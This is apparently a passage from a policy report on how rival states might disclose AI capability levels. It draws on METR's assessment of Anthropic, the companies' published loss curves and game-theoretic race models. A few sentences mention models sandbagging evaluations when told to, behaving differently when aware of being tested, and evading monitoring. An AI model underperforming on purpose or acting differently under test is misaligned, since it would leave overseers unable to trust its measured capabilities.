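METR gave readers more information in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews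 and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had almost tripled. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed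 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster. This is a commercial version of the trade-off between transparency and security.

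METR negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, a safeguard that would be useful between states. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more capability from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, but METR wrote that readers still had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

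Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Without seeing it, readers could accept or reject METR's interpretation, but they could not offer a better one.

The redactions mattered in an argument on the internet forum LessWrong. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, proposed another cause. OpenAI's scores had begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic had made the same change in training a year later. The public figures fit both explanations. Evidence of what had changed inside Anthropic would help a reader choose between them, but much of it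 was redacted.

The acceleration itself was easier to see. nostalgebraist argued that it showed up in ordinary ECI scores, without any internal data. Mowshowitz thought the internal models added something important, because with public models alone one could still claim that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos models and then continued at the old pace. The scores of later, unreleased models made that claim hard to defend.

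METR had plotted those unreleased models under numbered labels, and within days the LessWrong user dprkay was trying to identify them (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). dprkay noticed that "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" had the same dates as two public models and inferred that each pair were versions of the same underlying system. The scores within each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent AECI trend of 29 points a year. dprkay also took "Model 4" for a Mythos model because of its timing and high score.

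Nobody has confirmed these guesses, but an intelligence service choosing a target would not need certainty, and it would have sources that a hobbyist lacks. If states replaced names with numbers in their declarations, they would also have to give less precise dates, which would make it harder for the rival to spot a jump in capability.

By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though the terms let it redact any part or veto publication. But those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the later team had seen its research data. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an evaluator with deeper access may be able to publish less of what it finds.

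The later assessment also showed how an inspector can depend on its host. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An inspector working between two rival states would face similar pressure from both.

### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

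On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, a measure that companies had kept closely secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he admitted that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the harm. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none would cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

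Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. To measure the loss, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Pachocki's term "log-perplexity" means the loss itself. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

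*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the loss data, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an internal model from the same month.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times.

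OpenAI took the underlying measurements on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Keeping this text private stops it from leaking into training data, but also prevents outsiders from checking the figures. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but mentions a possible problem with the early part of the curve, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

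If the figures are right, they are useful to a rival. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. A rival could therefore expect these capabilities in February or March 2027, though the fast trend is based on less than a year of data. A delay would have protected the November model's score, which was both current and exact.

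gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, used the curve to reconstruct OpenAI's schedule. gw noted that the bend falls at about the date of a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI had publicly said brought two years of research to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are also consistent with outsiders' estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw suggested that OpenAI had fixed long-standing problems in pretraining, put its accumulated research to use, and then scaled up quickly. This account of a competitor's development programme may be wrong, but it is detailed, and gw assembled it from one published curve and some public remarks.

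### Anthropic replies, in different units

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's own curve. He also published AECI scores, including those of three internal models.

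After OpenAI's post, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its losses. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that METR's unredacted assessment already contained them. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld the figures on 5 November and released them on 4 December, after OpenAI had published its own. A rival's recent disclosures may considerably affect what a company considers too sensitive to share.

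The table gives a selection of both companies' figures, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unpublished |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
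| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two columns of losses are in different units, so Anthropic's far lower figures don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 195 tokens with an average loss of 0.60 (invented figures). Both have a total loss of 117, so they predict the passage equally well, although the second model's loss per token is a third lower. The companies also cannot have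 used the same test text, because OpenAI's is private.

OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the tokens would not be hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Two rival states might prefer to keep their units incompatible, so that each could notice a sudden acceleration in the other's trend without learning who was ahead. A band gives an approximate level but shows jumps poorly. A curve in private units could therefore be the better choice for a pacing agreement, where each side mainly fears that the other will speed up. But a state could change the test or invent the results without its rival noticing. Kaplan gave up most of the secrecy anyway by publishing AECI scores for both companies' models on one scale.

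### What the curves revealed about internal models

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it already had an internal model from September that scored 2.4 AECI points higher. Its November internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, or about three months of progress at 29 points a year. Anyone who judged Anthropic's capabilities by its products would have underestimated them by that much.

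A treaty that covered only released models would also have hidden most of the acceleration on this measure from a rival. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.237 among released models, or about 0.022 a year, which is hardly faster. If the November internal model is the end point instead, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Each rate is rough because it comes from only two models.

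Kaplan and McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. This bears on domestic regulation, because California's and New York's AI safety laws use 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. It may matter even more to a foreign government that is short of chips, because it suggests that a country can reach the frontier with a smaller training run than people had assumed. Neither an exact nor a banded capability score would have revealed this. 机器之心 published the main figures from Kaplan's post in Chinese before 7 a.m. Beijing time the same morning.

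### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Kaplan published the curve but argued against basing a shared limit on loss. His first objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 as the example. Their losses were almost the same, at 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed the stronger o3.

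Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could manipulate its measured loss. It could raise the loss without weakening the finished product, either by changing how it ends pretraining or by training the model on something other than next-token prediction. This would hardly affect sales, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. To look weak on the ECI, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

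Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero. An auditor would catch this at once. To catch subtler versions, auditors might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

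Kaplan's market argument is much weaker for states. A government that wants to declare a low ECI score for an internal model has no customers to lose. It could tell the model to do badly on the tests, or it could leave out the best runs. Outsiders could not test the model to find out.

Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models from the same generation, the largest showed the least misaligned behaviour (acting against its developer's intentions), scoring 2.67 against the smallest's 3.19. He calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. He would instead keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures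 of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test the internal models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators.

The two kinds of measure also give conflicting evidence about whether a jump has happened. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, but its index scores show no comparable change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, better prediction would not translate evenly into better results on tasks that reward long reasoning. Until this is settled, the same state would seem to be racing if it declared its loss but on trend if it declared its ECI.

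Even nominally similar indexes can differ by more than the width of a 5-point band. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch AI's, while Fable 5 scores 169.9 and 162.5. The differences are 5.4 and 7.4 points, so subtracting a fixed amount would not reconcile the indexes, although Epoch AI changed its method between the two measurements, which may explain part of this. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A country that used its own version of the index could therefore land in a different band from the one its rival would have assigned, even if neither made a false statement.

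### What carries over to states

Companies chose what to publish, and both chief scientists had a proposal to promote. Pachocki published loss because he wanted limits based on it, and Kaplan published examples that show where loss fails. Other developers, including Google, had not joined in. The record is therefore better evidence of what companies are willing to reveal than of what rivals would demand. It contains no known case of a competitor gaining from a disclosure. Anthropic's fear that the redacted details would speed up others may be well founded, but nobody can test it without the details.

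Outsiders working in their spare time used dates, scores and public remarks to propose identities for unnamed models and to reconstruct a training schedule, in one case within days. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, so removing names or explanations from a declaration gives weak protection if the dates and exact scores remain. The UK institute's approach held up better because it withheld the questions as well as the names, but this means its results can't reassure anyone about a particular rival.

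Competition between companies is also gentler than competition between states. OpenAI and Anthropic work under the same government, can go to the same courts, and don't expect each other to respond to a high score with sabotage or war. If Anthropic still withheld most of the key evidence from METR's readers, a government would probably withhold more. But a government that feared a surprise attack might disclose more in exchange for reassurance than a company would for good publicity.

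METR's role in its assessment is the closest existing model for the third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest. The public accepted METR's conclusion to the extent that it trusted METR, which had chosen its own methods and could say where the redactions mattered. Rival states would need an inspector that both trusted as much, or a way to check the conclusion without trusting anyone.

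## What race models say about knowing a rival's level

Even if two states could check each other's reports perfectly, they might be safer not knowing each other's capability levels. A state that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to skip safety work, while one that learns its rival is far behind has room to be careful. Several formal models compare these effects. Their results differ, mostly because of different assumptions about luck, hostility and whether the race happens only once.

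### Capability, corner-cutting and disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams, which could be states, has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

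Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds the rival winning safely as bad as a disaster. Capability is measured in units of what a team gains by dropping every precaution, so if μ = 2, luck and talent can put one team ahead of another by up to twice that gain.

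The table gives the safety level that teams choose in equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The level cannot exceed 1. The last column is for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What teams know | Safety they choose | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ/(en) | 0% |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% |
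| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ/e (the leader) | 42% |

The last formula is the easiest to derive. To overtake a leader with safety s, a team that trails by Δ has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The trailing team therefore gains nothing by overtaking once Δ is at least es, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken. When the teams are tied, Δ is zero and neither team takes any precautions.

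A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. If it is strong, it expects to win anyway and stays careful, so only weak teams gamble. For two teams and a wide enough range of capabilities (μ ≥ 1 + e), the formulas for the risk simplify to

own capability known: (1 + e)²/(3μ²)

both capabilities known: e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When the teams also know each other's capability, a disaster can happen whenever the two are close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information.

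The curse depends on enmity. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. Less hostile teams can therefore be safer when capabilities are public, at least when corner-cutting matters a good deal compared with capability. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk directly. With μ = 1 and public capabilities, going from e = 1 to e = 0.5 cuts it from 67% to 42%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of the winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that every company values as much as its own profit, the effective enmity halves.

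Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but states can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. A developer that can forecast from its own loss curve is no longer that ignorant. The practical choice is whether states know only their own level or also their rival's.

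### How decisive the race is

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build this into a race between two states. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the race's *decisiveness*. In a decisive race, a small lead in score makes victory very likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

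Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects here. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the lead is unlikely to change hands, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. The second effect dominates when m is high and enmity is strong. When m is low, cutting corners only slightly improves the chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful and the first effect dominates. With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at about m = 6. Below that, it is safer for states to know each other's exact capabilities than for each to know only its own.

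Above the switch, exact knowledge may not do much harm. At the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for an infinitely decisive race give a risk of 49.5% in both conditions.

Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confidently people predict progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it raced. AI in late 2026 looks more like 1942, given that OpenAI's chief scientist ties the next transformative capabilities to a particular value of the loss. But reasoning models upset simple extrapolations in 2024, and another such surprise could let a laggard win. If the race is as decisive as the forecasts suggest, it is harder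 to justify having hostile states declare exact scores to each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical cases. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Most countries that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons stay out of that race. The paper uses the missile race of the late 1950s to argue that a large gap is dangerous when nobody can verify it. Khrushchev boasted about the Soviet Union's missile production, American estimates greatly overstated how many missiles it had, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

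These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. The theory implies that the United States would have stood down in 1957 if Khrushchev had *proved* his lead, which is hard to believe. States without nuclear weapons also have other reasons to stay out of the race, such as the threat of retaliation and the promise of civilian technology.

### What bands do to a race

Neither model includes banded reports. The calculation below adds them to Armstrong and colleagues' model, and this extension is original to this report.

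In an example with e = 1 and μ = 2, two states each know their own capability exactly and truthfully report which of four bands it falls in: 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 or 1.5 to 2. Because enmity is at its maximum, the race is mathematically the same as a sealed-bid auction. A state's capability corresponds to the value it places on the prize, its score to its bid, and its safety to the value minus the bid. The theory of auctions between unequal bidders then gives the safety levels.

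If both states report the same band, of width w, each sets its safety at its distance above the bottom of the band, divided by 1 + e. The risk is

1 − 2w / (3(1 + e))

which comes to 83% for these bands. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Bands reported | How often | Risk with no reports | Risk with exact reports | Risk with bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% | 46% | 83% | 83% |
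| Adjacent | 37.5% | 38% | 50% | 66% |
| One band between them | 25% | 25% | 8% | 25% |
| Two bands between them | 12.5% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | 100% | 33% | 42% | 52% |

Banded disclosure does worst overall because it reveals when two states are close, which intensifies the race, but often hides large gaps that would ease the race if they were known.

When two states report the same band, the average risk is as high as with exact scores. The strongest possible state, with a capability of 2, would take every precaution if it knew nothing about its rival, but it cuts its safety to 25% once both states have reported the top band. Narrower bands raise the risk for states that share a band, to 92% when the bands are 0.25 wide.

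States in adjacent bands may be almost level or nearly a full unit apart, and they cannot tell which. If they are at 0.55 and 1.45, a leader with exact reports would see a gap of 0.9 and choose a safety level of 90%. With bands, it chooses about 52% because its rival may be just below the edge at 1. If the states are at 0.975 and 1.025, the leader keeps its safety at about 21% because its rival may be further back. The laggard cuts its own to about 6%, overtakes the leader and wins. Over all pairs in adjacent bands, the laggard wins about one race in eight, whereas it never wins in this model when both capabilities are public.

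Reporting capability in bands makes the race safer when it proves that the rival can't overtake the leader. At maximum enmity, the leader can take full safety precautions without losing if the bottom of its band is at least one full unit above the top of its rival's. If there is one band between theirs, the reports don't prove a large enough lead, and the risk is the same as with no reports.

To apply this to real scores, a government would need to know how many ECI points a developer gains by dropping its precautions, and nobody has published that figure. If it were 10 points (an invented number), the bands in the example would be 5 points wide. The best American and Chinese models of September 2026, which scored 162.5 and 157.3, would then have been in adjacent bands, and the lead would have had to be at least 10 points for the bands to guarantee calm.

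The example uses a setting that is unfavourable to disclosure, and its percentages are not forecasts. With less enmity, exact reports look better, but bands still do poorly. At e = 0.5, two states in the same band run a 78% risk with bands and a 67% risk with exact scores. A less decisive race would be safer whatever the states reported, and exact reports might then carry less risk than silence. It is an open question whether bands would too.

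### Which ranges a state can credibly report

The calculation assumed the reports were true. If nobody can check them, a state that wants to look stronger than it is will exaggerate, and its rival will expect it to. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed sender and a receiver have partly conflicting interests, the sender can credibly convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

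Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through an example that translates easily into capability scores. Suppose a state's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 160 to 180, and the state wants its rival to believe a figure 2 points above the truth. An exact report is useless, because a state at 165 would say 167, the rival would subtract 2, and the state would then say 169. But the state can credibly report one of two ranges, "160 to 166" or "166 to 180". The rival guesses 163 if it hears the lower range and 173 if it hears the upper one. A state at exactly 166 wants the rival to think 168, which is halfway between the guesses, so it has no preference between the two reports. States below 166 prefer to report the lower range and states above 166 prefer the upper one, so no state gains by lying.

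The ranges have to be unequal. Dean (2017) derives in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, that neighbouring ranges differ in width by four times the exaggeration the sender wants. Here the ranges are 6 and 14 points wide, a difference of 8. A state that wanted to look *weaker* would need the narrow range at the top. The more a state wants to exaggerate, the fewer ranges it can credibly report, and if it wants to seem 5 points stronger than it is, no message is credible.

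Diplomats could not avoid this by agreeing on 5-point bands. With the same 2-point exaggeration, a state at 164 would want its rival to think it was at 166. It would report the 165 to 170 band, because the rival would then estimate 167.5, which is closer to 166 than the 162.5 it would estimate from the true band. Every state in the top 2 points of its band would also report the next band up, unless it was already in the highest.

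A little random error in the channel can make reports slightly more informative. If the error affects one message in 126, the rival trusts low reports less, and Blume and colleagues find that the sender can then credibly distinguish three ranges instead of two. But the rival's expected squared error falls by only about 3%.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but not lie. If scores could be checked, states could use whatever bands they liked, but refusing to report would look suspicious because a rival would expect any state with a reassuring score to show it.

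### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

Some states want their rivals to stay uncertain, and Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, ask whether this uncertainty can also benefit the rivals. In their model, a big power faces a small one that can pay to develop advanced weapons, though it may fail. Inspectors could establish for certain whether it has them. The big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always does, or an opportunist, who attacks if he thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The small power does not know which it faces.

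If inspections are routine, an opportunist can see that an unarmed small power is an easy target, so the small power always tries to arm. Without inspections, the opportunist hesitates because it cannot tell whether the small power is armed. This protects the small power and gives it less reason to pay for weapons. A small power that is armed also keeps its weapons hidden, because the big power might take a display of them as a sign of a reckless leader who would share them with terrorists.

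Whether the big power gains depends mainly on how costly the weapons are to develop:

- If they are so costly that the small power would not arm even in the open, ambiguity has no benefit and inspections are better.
- If they are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway. An opportunist then prefers inspections, which at least prevent it from attacking an armed country by mistake.
- In between, ambiguity reduces the chance of arming so much that doves, hawks and opportunists all do better with it.

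Demanding inspections can also backfire. In one equilibrium only opportunists demand them, so the small power reads the demand as a warning and arms.

This supports using one wide band at the bottom of the AI capability scale. A state that trails badly could report "below 165" without showing how weak it is, and might feel less need to rush. The band would have to include some scores that would tempt a rival to strike and some that would not. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, finds that ambiguity can also help a state with two enemies, one that would attack if the state were weak and another that would strike first if the state were growing strong.

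Ambiguity can still fail to deter an attack. Saddam Hussein refused to dispel the doubt about Iraq's weapons because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies, but they attacked anyway. The model also treats capability as something a country either has or lacks, and it treats hidden weapons as useful in defence, but a high AI test score doesn't obviously help a country defend itself.

### A rival's success as information

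A capability report can also reveal that something is possible. This matters when a developer is unsure whether to continue with an expensive line of research. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms whose project has a hard early stage that may be impossible. As long as both would announce a success at once, the belief that the stage is feasible falls with every month of silence:

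belief after time t = αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, α is the initial belief that the stage is feasible, and H is the rate at which each firm would succeed if it were. If α is 50% and H is 0.5 a year, the belief falls to 12% after two years without news. If one firm then announces a success, the belief jumps to 100%, and a rival that was about to give up has good reason to continue.

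Firms in the model therefore disclose an early success to get credit for it, but keep a later one secret in the hope that the rival will quit. So a state would most dislike a duty to report when it had just succeeded and its rival was becoming discouraged.

In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that makes an announcement also gives its rival the solution. A test score would not reveal the solution, so the closer comparison is an earlier model by Choi, which they summarise. In Choi's model, firms cannot hide a success, and each success helps the rival by showing that the problem is easier than it feared. Bands give some protection against this because a small gain may stay inside a band. But if a score jumped from "165 to 170" to "180 to 185", every laboratory in the rival country would learn that a large improvement is within reach, even with no hint of the method.

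### What the models leave out

The race models above all measure capability on a single scale. An ECI score can hide a special strength, so two states in the same band might cut corners because they think the race is close, when one of them is well ahead in the field that matters. A wide gap in general scores could also hide a near tie in the skill that decides the outcome.

The models also fix each state's resources in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that such races are too short for budgets to change much. That seems doubtful for AI, because a government that learned it was behind could order more chips as well as cut back on safety. The models therefore leave out part of the harm that disclosure might do.

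Both race models also initially assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the risk rises whatever the states know about each other. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and the loser tends to be more careless than the winner. This version fits AI better, because a lagging state's system can also do damage.

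Even the claim that a wide gap is calming is disputed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. If governments behave the same way, disclosing that two states' scores fall in widely separated bands could alarm the trailing state rather than calm it.

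That experiment ran over several rounds, whereas states in the main race models choose their level of safety once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also treats the race as a series of steps, and at each step a team can follow or ignore safety precautions. In a single contest, a state can use its rival's score only to decide how hard to race, but over repeated rounds it can also slow down on condition that its rival does too, which requires information on whether the rival has done so.

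*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, and can then leave both sides better off.

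The case for secrecy is therefore strongest between hostile states that have no agreement and expect one decisive contest.

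## What race models say about late news of a rival's progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if everyone else paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such a deal was very hard to enforce. Rivals who would pause on that condition need to see each other slow down, and late reports delay that evidence. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out the harm this delay causes.

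### Why two rivals stop when they can see each other

The model has two firms whose technology advances at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have.

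Each firm wants to maximise

payoff = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) π(x(s), y(s)) ds

x is the firm's technology at time s, y is its rival's, π is the resulting profit and r is the discount rate. Λ(s) is the total disaster hazard accumulated by time s, so e^(−Λ(s)) is the chance that no disaster has happened by then.

Suppose the rival has already stopped. If the firm continues for a short time dt, it raises its future profits by a fraction m·dt, but it loses them all with probability λ·dt, where λ is the current hazard. It should continue while m is larger than λ and stop when they are equal. If m is 0.5 a year and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows continuously at 40% a year, the firm stops after 2.3 years.

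When the two firms are level in the race, there is also a point at which m first falls to λ. At that point, a firm would stop if it saw its rival stop. If each firm sees the other's moves at once, either can therefore end the danger by stopping, without losing ground. Going on would be worth less to it, even if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with instant observation, the technology never passes this point in any equilibrium. Either both firms stop there together, or both stop earlier, at different times.

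### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm learn of its rival's stop after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it does not include the date of the stop. If a firm has heard nothing, its rival may still be racing, or it may have stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

A firm that stops first has two problems during the delay. Its rival pulls ahead, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still advancing. In the paper's main example, profit is e^(αx − βy) and the hazard λ is constant and larger than α, so both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Per unit of current profit, the options are worth

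both stop now: 1/r

both race for ever: 1/(r + λ − α + β)

stop first and wait for the rival to notice: (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω)

Fudenberg and Koh use r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. With these numbers, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.18. The table gives the value of stopping first, with time in years. The last column applies the same reasoning to a fixed delay, which a treaty would probably set.

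| Delay | Random, with this average | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.01 |
| 3 months | 7.66 | 7.35 |
| 12 months | 4.68 | 3.14 |
| 5 years | 1.94 | 0.75 |

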